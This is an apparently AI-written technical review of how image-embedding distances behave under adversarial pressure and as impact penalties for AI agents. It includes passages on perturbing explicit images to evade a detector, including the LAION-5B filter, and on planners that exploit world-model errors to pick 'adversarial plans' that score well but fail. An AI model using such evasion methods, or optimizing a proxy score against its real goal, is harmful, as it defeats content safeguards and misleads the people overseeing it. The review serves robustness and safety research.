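Platforms and dataset builders use image distances to detect sexually explicit pictures, and people who share such pictures have a reason to evade detection. Croce and colleagues built a detector from a pool of 1,500 labelled images, divided equally between neutral, explicit and borderline ones. It gives each new picture the label of the nearest picture in the pool. The simulated attacker, who knew the encoder but not the pool, altered an explicit picture to move its embedding towards those of 16 other neutral images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

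Without an attack, standard CLIP recognized 91.6% of the explicit images, DreamSim 95.6% and CLIP with FARE 92.2%. Under attack, standard CLIP recognized 4.2% and DreamSim 5.4%. R-LPIPS recognized 35.2%, the better version of LipSim 26.2% and CLIP with FARE 75.0%. With CLIP with FARE, 18.6% of the attacked images still passed as neutral. The opposite attack made 34.2% of neutral images pass as explicit, so false alarms were easier to induce than misses.

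Tuning the robust CLIP encoder on NIGHTS raised its score on attacked explicit images to 78.8% but lowered its score on unattacked ones to 85.0%. Its accuracy on neutral images also fell, from 88.6% to 78.4%. Croce and colleagues interpret these drops as overfitting to the 2AFC task. The encoder that best matches human judgments of which of two images is more similar to a reference may therefore be worse at a related task that relies on the same distances.

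They also attacked a detector that the builders of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, had used to clean their data. That detector adds a small classifier to CLIP embeddings. It recognized 99.6% of explicit images without an attack, 28.2% when the attacker knew only the CLIP encoder, and none when the attacker also knew the classifier. Rejecting an image whenever either this detector or the robust one flagged it raised the 28.2% to 91.0%, but only 9.3% of neutral images then got through when an attacker tried to make them look explicit.

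### Newer metrics and the cost of robustness

Metrics from 2026 have improved on some of these results. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) trained a metric that rates a distorted picture against its original. They perturbed half of the images in each training batch and used the clean half, which had known human ratings, as anchors. If people rated a picture between two anchors, the training loss penalizes the metric whenever an attack pushes the picture's score above the upper anchor's or below the lower one's.

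On BAPPS, this metric scored 78.2% without an attack and at least 56.1% under each of seven attacks at 8/255 that were not used in its training. The worst of them reduced standard LPIPS from 74.2% to 10.2%. Training LPIPS with the same anchors raised its score under that attack to 48.6%, but it scored 45.9% under another. The new metric stayed above chance, unlike the robust CLIP encoders, although the two studies used different attacks. BiRQA also measures loss of picture quality, which is closer to the judgements collected in BAPPS than to a change in what a scene contains.

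More data helps too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders trained adversarially on image-text pairs from the web, and then on ImageNet, resisted attacks better than encoders whose adversarial training used only ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The test used a small perturbation limit of 1/255. But scaling may come to require a great deal of computation. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best classifier had reached 74% accuracy under attack with about 10²¹ training operations, and reaching the expected plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

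Attacks are also improving. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) argues that developers train CLIP against perturbations that are too weak. These perturbations lower the plain CLIP similarity between an image and its caption, but they are less effective against measures that compare parts of the image with detailed descriptions. An encoder trained only on such examples is less robust than it could be.

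Robust training also has a drawback that agreement scores may not show. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder less sensitive to pixel changes in general, and therefore less expressive. It warns against relying on such fine-tuning as the only defence. Croce and colleagues' robust encoders also lost accuracy in identifying what ordinary photographs show.

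This loss matters for consequential changes because these tests treat every change below the limit as one the metric should ignore. An ℓ2 limit of 3 allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white. On a medication chart far from the camera, that could turn a 1 into a 7. A metric whose distances didn't change after this edit would do well on the robustness test but fail to register the altered dose. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 rules out that high-contrast edit but still allows a faint one, for instance on a badly lit chart.

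Researchers have been more careful about this assumption with text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports the first adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's text encoder. The study left out changes to whole tokens (words or pieces of words) because they often alter a sentence's meaning. Training an encoder to ignore every one-word substitution would also train it to ignore the change from "withhold" to "administer". The study did not test attacks that perturb an image and its text together.

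### What a mathematical bound guarantees

No finite set of attacks can rule out a better one. A Lipschitz bound can, because it limits how far any perturbation can move the embedding. An encoder φ is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and y,

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

Let b be the camera image of the baseline, s the image of the changed room and D the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Someone disguises the change by adding a perturbation δ of length at most e to s. Going from b to s by way of the disguised image can't be shorter than going directly, so

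$$D(b,s) \le D(b,\,s+\delta) + D(s+\delta,\,s) \le D(b,\,s+\delta) + Le$$

and therefore

$$D(b,\,s+\delta) \ge D(b,s) - Le$$

If an embedding has Lipschitz constant L, perturbing one of two inputs by e changes the distance between their embeddings by at most L times e. With L = 1, an original distance of 0.5 and a perturbation of size 0.2, the measured distance stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Resistance to perturbations depends on how large the original distance is relative to L. Shrinking all the embeddings would therefore gain nothing, because it would reduce the distance and L in the same proportion.

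The argument needs a distance for which detours are never shorter, and the common form of cosine distance, 1 − sim, lacks this property. For LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues proved a similar bound directly. If every embedding has length one and L = 1, then

$$|d(x_1+\delta,\,x_2) - d(x_1,x_2)| = \big|\big(\varphi(x_1+\delta) - \varphi(x_1)\big)\cdot\varphi(x_2)\big| \le \|\varphi(x_1+\delta) - \varphi(x_1)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

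The first inequality holds because the dot product of a vector with one of length one can't exceed the vector's own length.

Engineers get a known L by constraining each layer. Brau and colleagues explain that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too. For an ordinary trained network, this product is usually too large to be a useful bound. The attention layers in transformers have no finite constant, which excludes most CLIP and DINO encoders. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore built a new network from constrained layers, trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, and then tuned it on NIGHTS.

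For each NIGHTS triplet, one can calculate a radius within which no perturbation of the reference image changes LipSim's choice. If the variants are x₀ and x₁, the radius is the difference between their distances from the reference, divided by the length of φ(x₀) − φ(x₁). For example, if the distances are 0.20 and 0.30 and that length is 0.5, the radius is 0.2. The certified score is the percentage of triplets on which LipSim agrees with people and the radius is at least the stated size. The table gives these scores for three versions of LipSim, each trained with a different required gap between the two distances.

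| Score | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58 | 83.33 | 82.89 |
| Certified at 36/255 | 62.88 | 65.40 | 66.39 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 35.36 | 43.69 | 44.90 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 11.18 | 21.11 | 23.46 |

Requiring a larger gap improved the guarantees but slightly reduced ordinary agreement, which was more than ten points below DreamSim's in any case. The radii are very small ℓ2 lengths. The largest, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, shifts each colour value by about 0.25/255. A perturbation that shifts every value by 4/255, the limit in Croce and colleagues' attacks, has an ℓ2 length of about 6, and the bound gives a distance of 0.5 no protection against a perturbation of that size.

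A certified score is a guaranteed minimum, and LipSim scored much higher than that against actual attacks. The version that scored 85.58% without an attack scored 82.89% against perturbations of length 0.5 and 61.84% at length 3, where DreamSim scored 0.93%. When Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to increase the distance between a picture and its perturbed copy using perturbations of length 1, LipSim's distances stayed close to zero, although the bound alone would have allowed a cosine distance of up to 0.5.

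The guarantee also depends on the software that calculates it. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one program that certified a classifier as robust on 98.42% of a standard set of handwritten digits. Attacks within the certified radius succeeded on an even larger share of the digits. Such errors commonly come from a routine that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If the routine stops early, it underestimates the constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

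Even a correct certificate shows only that a result is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong about everything near it. Suppose the altered dose moves the embedding by 0.02. With L = 1 and a perturbation of size 0.2 disguising the change, the bound guarantees only that the distance is at least −0.18, which is true of any distance. Even without the disguise, the change produces almost no penalty.

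A Lipschitz bound can cause such a miss. If the chart is far from the camera and the new digit changes three pixels by a tenth of the brightness range in each colour channel, the Euclidean distance between the two images is 0.3. With L = 1, their embeddings can then differ by at most 0.3, which limits the cosine distance to 0.045. A moved chair that changes 3,000 pixels by the same amount produces a Euclidean distance of about 9.5, so the bound allows the cosine distance to reach its maximum. Further training on human judgements could not raise the 0.045 limit for the changed dose without giving up the bound.

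## Different inputs with nearly the same embedding

If an encoder places two inputs that people see as wholly different at nearly the same point, an impact penalty that uses the encoder could miss a change of any size. This is a more serious problem for the penalty than the opposite case, in which an imperceptible perturbation moves the embedding a long way.

A model metamer is an input built to produce the same activations in a model as a different input. The name comes from research on colour vision. Human eyes have three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both. An encoder also reduces a large input to fewer numbers, so it has metamers too.

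### Why such inputs must exist

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a typical embedding contains 768. For a small change Δ to an image x, the encoder behaves almost like a linear function:

$$\varphi(x+\Delta) \approx \varphi(x) + J\Delta$$

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with 768 rows and 150,528 columns that records how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. To first order, the embedding stays the same whenever JΔ = 0. This is a system of 768 equations in 150,528 unknowns, so at least 149,760 independent directions satisfy it. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, make this argument for any network with more inputs than outputs. Doubling the length of the embedding would still leave at least 148,992 such directions.

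These directions leave the embedding unchanged only to first order, so a long step in one of them may still change it. But a search can repeatedly take a short step, recalculate J and choose a new direction, moving far from the original image while keeping nearly the same embedding.

The count doesn't show whether any of these directions matter to people. People ignore sensor noise and the exact grain of a wall, and a good encoder should too. Salman and colleagues therefore looked for harmful cases by adjusting one photograph until its embedding nearly matched that of a photograph of something else. They used CLIP and ImageBind, a model that extends CLIP's space to other kinds of data. Changes too small to notice were enough for every image they tried.

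Some details disappear before the image reaches the encoder, because most systems shrink it first. If the software averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, brightness values of 100 and 140 become 120, and so do 80 and 160. A digit drawn in alternating lighter and darker columns could therefore be visible at full size but vanish from the smaller image.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built such pairs for real resizing routines, which are more complicated but also use whole-number weights. The two images in each pair have opposite correct answers to the same question but become identical after resizing. The distance between them is then zero whichever encoder follows, so at least some of the ignored directions matter to people. The construction worked for 17 of 20 preprocessing configurations, and the team showed that it cannot work for the other three.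 Encoding an enlarged crop of the chart could recover the digit, but the designer would need to know where to crop.

### Metamers that people cannot recognize

The most thorough test of what networks ignore comes from Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with white noise and repeatedly adjusted it, leaving the network unchanged, to reduce

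$$\frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|}$$

where x is a natural image or sound, x′ is the metamer in progress and a denotes the activations at a chosen stage of the network. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of random natural pairs did, and if the network assigned both to the same category. In these networks, each stage depends only on the one before, so a match at one stage carries through to all later ones.

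Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a noise mask, and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The team tested ten standard image networks, with about 20 participants in each experiment. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, and people recognized them. Recognition declined from stage to stage and was near chance for metamers from the last stages, although the networks still classified them correctly.

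Audio networks gave a similar result. Participants heard two-second clips and chose which of 793 words was spoken in the middle. They recognized far fewer words in metamers from late network stages, which sounded like noise.

Four networks trained without labels had the same problem, so labels don't explain it. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help, and neither did training with random perturbations. Adversarial perturbations of the same size did make the metamers more recognizable, but people still recognized late-stage metamers from every network less well than natural images. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, so a designer can't substitute a robustness score for a metamer test.

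Other networks also failed to recognize most late-stage metamers of a standard network. In general, people recognized a network's metamers about as well as other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and that recognition doesn't require ignoring it.

Two images that match at a late stage of a network can still differ at earlier stages. A distance that includes early layers, as LPIPS does, would therefore register many of these metamers as different, but it would probably also raise more false alarms. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered pictures along directions taken from different layers of a robust network until eight participants could just tell them from the originals. Participants viewed the pictures away from the centre of gaze. Changes based on the earliest layer had to be physically larger before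 people noticed them, so a distance that relies on that layer may count changes people can't see.

The recognition test is also lenient, because participants only had to name the right category. A metamer of the hospital room would pass if everyone recognized a hospital room, even if the medication chart showed a different dose.

### Using several encoders together

If metamers mostly depend on the peculiarities of one network, a second network should give the two inputs different embeddings. A designer could then catch these metamers by measuring the distance with several encoders and using the largest.

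Counting dimensions shows that some shared metamers must remain. Ten encoders with 768 numbers each still leave at least 142,848 input directions that none of them registers to first order. It would take at least 196 such encoders, with no overlap between them, to bring that count to zero. A distance that responded to every direction would bring back the false alarms of pixel comparison. The remaining metamers are therefore a problem only if they look different to people.

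In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted a noise image to match several networks, switching to the next network every ten steps for 40,000 steps in total. With four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, even late-stage metamers became recognizable. Other networks identified about 42% of them on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

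This supports the use of several encoders, with some reservations. Recognition was tested on about 25 other networks, not on human participants. The late stage tested was 80% of the way through each network, so final embeddings could do worse. The method failed with four standard transformers, and adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often misidentified. Most CLIP and DINO encoders are transformers, so combining them may help less than combining convolutional networks.

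Combining networks of different designs may catch changes that a single design misses. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) grouped 80 networks into 15 families and fitted each network to predict brain responses to images. They then built metamers that matched all the networks in one family and tested them on the other families. Their error measure is 0 when the predicted responses are identical and 1 when they differ as much as those for two unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 within the family used to build the metamer, which is low by design, and 0.413 in other families. A network from another family would therefore often register a difference, though a smaller one than between unrelated images.

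The choice of second network also matters. In one representative condition, metamers built for the VGG family preserved other families' responses fairly well, but metamers built for other families preserved VGG's responses less well. VGG would therefore be a better check on the other families than they would be on VGG. These were predicted brain responses, however, and distances between the original embeddings might behave differently.

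A second encoder helps most when the search did not include it. Lukas and colleagues matched every network in the group, as a search against the combined distance would. Robust encoders also tend to share errors. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with one adversarially trained network fool other networks more often than those made with a standard one, especially when the target is also adversarially trained. This is probably because adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar, more meaningful features. A group of robust encoders may therefore have more human-like metamers but provide fewer independent checks.

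### Training a network to ignore too much

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied inputs that people put in different categories but that produce the same network output. They called these invariance-based adversarial examples. To find them, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer has as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only 1,000 of them as category scores and ignores the rest.

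The team combined the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 categories. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard network. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, though the match was close rather than exact.

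Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the category but doesn't require it to use all the evidence. In one test, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, with the pixel's position indicating which digit it was. The network made no errors on the training data, but without the pixel it misclassified 57% of the digits. A new objective that discouraged leaving category information in the ignored numbers reduced the error rate to 35%.

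Adversarial training can make the problem worse when some changes within its size limit matter to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits. For each image, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. They also edited some images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

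Each pixel could change by up to 40% of the brightness range. At least 70% of the participants agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. A certified network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change within that limit, yet it agreed with people on only 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but its definition of a correct answer was the original label, even after the digit had changed.

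On the automatically generated examples that changed people's answers at this limit, an ordinary network agreed with the new answer 51% of the time, and five robust networks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Training against larger perturbations reduced agreement further. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 study, achieved relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack by training against them at the same time. People had to label the altered digits for this training because an earlier automatic method had labelled them incorrectly.

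These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable. Tramèr and colleagues studied final classifications under limited changes, and they note that their argument does not extend to earlier layers. They also cite research in which it was harder to find different inputs with similar features for robust networks. Robust training may therefore make a representation distance less likely to confuse wholly different scenes but also less able to register small, meaningful edits. A Lipschitz bound has the second effect by construction.

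Tramèr and colleagues also prove that an ideal distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone with one example of each label could classify a new input correctly by finding the nearest example. The proof applies to any labels, including "acceptable" and "harmful". So a distance that always ranked harmful changes above acceptable ones would already include the judgement about harm that an impact penalty was meant to avoid specifying.

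### Would a real scene ever produce a metamer?

Most late-stage metamers of standard networks look like static, which a hospital room camera would not record just because objects in the room had moved. This is a good reason not to treat the recognition scores as error rates for ordinary scenes. Feather and colleagues found that favouring smooth images during the search made metamers more recognizable, but still far less recognizable than natural images. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that starting from noise may show how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data, and that their main findings remain untested on more natural metamers.

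But a search that starts from noise can easily end in noise even if more natural metamers exist. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, restricted their search to the output of an image generator trained on naturalistic pictures. They looked for images whose activations at an early, middle or late stage of the network differed as much as possible from those of a reference image, while the activation of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", changed as little as possible. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the generator's 4,096 input numbers and kept the variants that best met this goal. The method needs only measurements of the network's activations, not gradients.

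The differences were mostly in brightness and contrast at the pixel level, in texture and colour at the middle stage, and in viewpoint or the number of objects at the late stage. In a 12-way test, 25 participants recognized images from an adversarially trained network better than those from a standard one. This advantage shrank at later stages, so adversarial training helped least with the more abstract changes.

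The search preserved one output unit rather than a whole embedding, and only approximately, so these images are not full metamers. In the pixel-level test, that unit's activation still fell by 34% on average. Ignoring viewpoint is also desirable in a unit that detects cups. The results do show that natural-looking images can differ in ways people notice and still produce a similar response, and that such images can be found without access to gradients.

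Evidence from unaltered images is more modest. *UISearch* (2025) reports average cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.96 between visibly different app screenshots, using versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It concludes that the encoders can barely tell the screens apart. The averages alone don't establish this, because similarities within a narrow range can still rank screens correctly. But in a penalty based on these embeddings, replacing one screen with a very different one would usually produce a cosine distance of only about 0.04 to 0.13.

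*Same Space or Not* (2026) tests this more directly with 1,000 questions, each showing four views, one of which contradicts the others about what the scene contains. People found the contradictory view 97% of the time. Choosing the view whose embedding had the lowest average cosine similarity to the rest was correct 17% to 22% of the time across 17 vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was only 5% to 10% when the contradiction was a swapped object, probably because differences in camera angle affected the embeddings more than the swap did. A penalty based on these distances could therefore be larger when a robot turns its camera than when it exchanges one object for another.

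## Agents that plan or train against an embedding distance

The attackers described so far could edit pixels directly. An agent can change what its camera records only by acting, so it can produce far fewer inputs than an attacker can. But an agent that plans or learns still searches thousands of courses of action for those that score well, and many current systems score them by embedding distance. Results from these systems are the closest available evidence on how an impact penalty would perform under optimization.

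These agents try to get close to a goal, whereas an impact penalty would keep an agent close to a baseline. Small distances score well in both cases. A small embedding distance between the goal and a state that is far from it is therefore a miss, just like a small embedding distance for a harmful change.

### How an agent plans with embeddings

A latent world model is a network that predicts the embeddings of future observations from planned actions. The designer specifies the task with a picture of the finished state, such as a cube in its target position. The encoder turns this picture into a goal embedding z_g. For a sequence of actions a, the world model predicts the embedding ẑ(a) of the final camera image, and the predicted cost is usually the squared distance between the two:

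$$\hat{c}(a) = \|\hat{z}(a) - z_g\|^2$$

To find actions with a low cost, many systems use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows in a typical set-up:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence would end, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Move the centre of the distribution to the average of those 30, and set its width to their spread.
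5. Repeat the first four steps 30 times, then carry out the sequence at the centre of the final distribution.

Nothing happens in the real environment until the last step. The search compares 9,000 sequences, and every comparison depends on predicted embeddings.

### When a longer search makes the plan worse

More rounds of search can produce worse plans. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this in simulation by stopping the search after every round and carrying out the plan it had reached. Their main case was DINO-WM, a world model that uses DINOv2 as its encoder, on a task called Wall, in which the agent must pass through a door to reach a point in another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted value that the search was minimizing kept falling throughout.

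Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when carried out. To measure how often a search replaces a good plan with an adversarial one, they count the problems that a plan from any round solved, then compute the share of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%).

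They ran this test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. The failures involved three world models and two planners, CEM and MPPI. MPPI averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with low costs. The predicted cost doesn't show which searches are safe.

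No other score based on the predictions separated failing plans from successful ones. On Wall problems that CEM had solved earlier in the search, the predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. A check for whether the predicted final embedding lay unusually far from the training data had an AUROC of 0.47. The search had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked like real endings that reached the goal.

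Limiting the agent to actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the limit had no effect, because the failing plans mostly used ordinary actions in combinations whose results the world model predicted wrongly.

### The round-trip check

A plan contains more information than an adversarial image does, because its actions have to match the changes the model predicts. Tian and colleagues use this to repair the planner. They train a small network g on recorded data to look at two successive embeddings and estimate the actions taken between them. During planning, they apply it to the predicted embeddings and penalize any mismatch with the planned actions:

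$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2$$

The world models predict one embedding for every block of five actions. H is the number of blocks, a_t is block t and s(a_t) is the sum of its five actions. The check compares sums because the same five moves in a different order usually lead to the same place, so a network can't recover the individual actions from the two embeddings. On one navigation task, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly but did no better on individual actions than guessing their average.

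The table shows how often the final plan succeeded for the seven combinations that lost many problems. LeWM is a small world model that learns its own encoder, and JEPA-WM is a third released model. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target pose.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
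| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time. It beat penalizing disagreement among five predictors, which reached 61% on Wall. But for planners that rarely lost problems, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes did harm, with one planner falling from 67% to 52%.

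An agent that replans can also recover from a bad plan. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins, and lets the agent replan. With this procedure, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still helped when the agent could replan, raising success from 70% to 81%.

### Wrong predictions or a wrong distance

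An adversarial plan could exploit a world model that predicts the wrong final embedding, or an encoder that gives a bad final state an embedding close to the goal's. Tian and colleagues also encoded the real final image and measured the distance from its embedding to the goal's, which makes it possible to tell these two errors apart. On Wall, that distance began to rise after round 11, just as success began to fall. The encoder's distance registered the failure once the plan had been carried out, so the search was exploiting the world model's wrong predictions.

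The error came from the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the position labels stored with them show only one. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. The search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. Retraining on corrected labels raised success to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%. The model's ordinary validation error had looked normal, so a designer relying on it would have missed the problem.

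The timing of the measurement therefore matters for an impact penalty. An agent that chooses its plan by predicted impact would be open to this error, but a penalty calculated from real images after the agent has acted would not. An inaction baseline would still have to be predicted, because nobody can photograph a state that never occurred.

Other experiments show that the distance can cause failures even when the predictions are right. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWM on TwoRoom, where a dot must move from one room to another through a doorway. Only the dot's position changes in the picture. The agent succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 recorded steps away, but only 27% when it was 75 steps away.

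To find out why, they placed the dot at every allowed position and measured the distance between each image's embedding and the goal's. Near the goal, this embedding distance tracked the length of the shortest route well. For one goal, the correlation between the two was 0.91 for positions within 12 pixels and −0.17 over the whole map. Some regions far from the goal had much lower embedding distances than their surroundings, and agents that entered one stayed there. In one failed attempt, the agent stopped 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at a position whose embedding distance was among the lowest 3% on the map.

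You et al. then removed prediction errors by running every candidate plan in the simulator and encoding the resulting image. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the longest range tested, for the plain distance and for a distance measured along a path (explained in the next part). In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task | Plain distance, learned predictions | Plain distance, exact predictions | Path distance, learned predictions | Path distance, exact predictions |
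|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| PushT | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

Exact predictions did little for the plain distance and slightly reduced its success on TwoRoom. In the shortest-range cases that exact predictions made worse, the agent stopped beside the doorway, where any move towards the goal would at first have increased the true distance. Prediction errors had probably pushed it past such points by accident. Searching four times as many candidates also helped little, raising the plain distance's success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

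### Distances that follow a route

The failures on TwoRoom did not occur because the embedding lacked the dot's position. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, recovered the position from LeWM's embeddings almost perfectly with a linear formula. They then split the difference δ between the predicted and goal embeddings into the part Pδ that lies along the position directions and the remainder:

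$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|P\delta\|^2 + \|(I-P)\delta\|^2$$

The position part made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance. On a set of distant goals, planning succeeded 1.7% of the time with either the full distance or the remainder alone, and 90.8% of the time with the position part alone. CLIP has a similar problem with the word "no". Its caption embeddings encode the word, but the word hardly affects how CLIP ranks pictures.

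One remedy is to keep only some of the embedding's directions. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, point out that LeWM's training pushes the embedding to vary equally in every direction, which fills unused directions with noise. They fit a linear model of how embeddings change over time and keep the directions it predicts best. This raised success by up to 54.7 percentage points on two-dimensional navigation, but it made little difference to Reacher and Cube, and PushT needed all the directions. A navigation planner can safely discard most of an embedding because its designer knows the task depends on position. An impact penalty is supposed to cover changes nobody has listed, so discarding directions might remove the one that encodes a medication chart.

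The path distance in the table above keeps the whole embedding but measures it differently. You and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of real images lie near a curved surface, as cities lie on the surface of the Earth. A straight line through the Earth is a poor guide to the length of a journey. They take 5,000 recorded images and connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The cost of a predicted ending q is the length of the shortest route through this network to the goal g:

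$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\big[\, \|q - v_i\| + D_{ij} + \|v_j - g\| \,\big]$$

Here v_i and v_j are recorded embeddings near q and g, and D_ij is the length of the shortest route between v_i and v_j. When q and g are very close, the method uses the ordinary distance between them. Replacing D_ij with the straight-line distance between v_i and v_j cut success on the longest TwoRoom problems from 94.6% to 41.3%, so the gain came from following the route.

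A few bad links can undo this gain. After retraining the world model, You and colleagues found that one of the networks contained two links that passed through the wall, joining images that looked alike but were a long walk apart. When the shortest route used one of these links, the agent succeeded only 16% of the time. Tasks that involve contact are also harder, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it but looks much like one that is holding it.

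Li and colleagues instead train a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two embeddings from the same recording. Planning to minimize this estimate raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7%, and from 32.7% to 84.0% with another world model. But the recordings have to cover the important places. In a separate test, success was 100% when they included many doorway crossings and 0% when they included few. On Cube, the best version raised success only from 6.7% to 11.0%.

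Both methods estimate how far the agent would have to travel from one state to another, which brings state distance closer to the reachability measures that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. But both are symmetric, so they give the same value in either direction. You and colleagues note that their network cannot represent changes that are easier one way than the other. This matters little in navigation but much more for an impact penalty. A vase can go from intact to broken in a single step, so a distance learned from elapsed time would tend to place the two states close together, even though the agent can never get back to the intact vase.

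### Training an agent on similarity

Planning leaves the agent's networks unchanged, but reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward to update the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, over many thousands of attempts. The simplest embedding-based reward, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the agent's current camera image and of the goal.

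Researchers continue to propose variants. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes rewarding a robot for ending close to the embeddings of earlier successes, and notes that this score is not a calibrated probability of success. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trains a language model with a reward based mainly on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and a reference text, and gives no reward when the similarity is below a minimum.

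The best early evidence for such rewards came from *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), in which Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. An agent received a reward of 1 when the CLIP similarity for its current goal exceeded the similarities for other possible goals by enough. As the agents earned more of this reward, they also completed more tasks. Across CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents.

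Baumli and colleagues saw no case in which true success fell while the measured reward kept rising, but they limit this finding to their training budget. That limit matters because the search in the Wall experiment would have shown only improvement if it had stopped after 10 rounds. Their design may also have helped, because each episode ended as soon as the agent received the reward, so it could not collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly.

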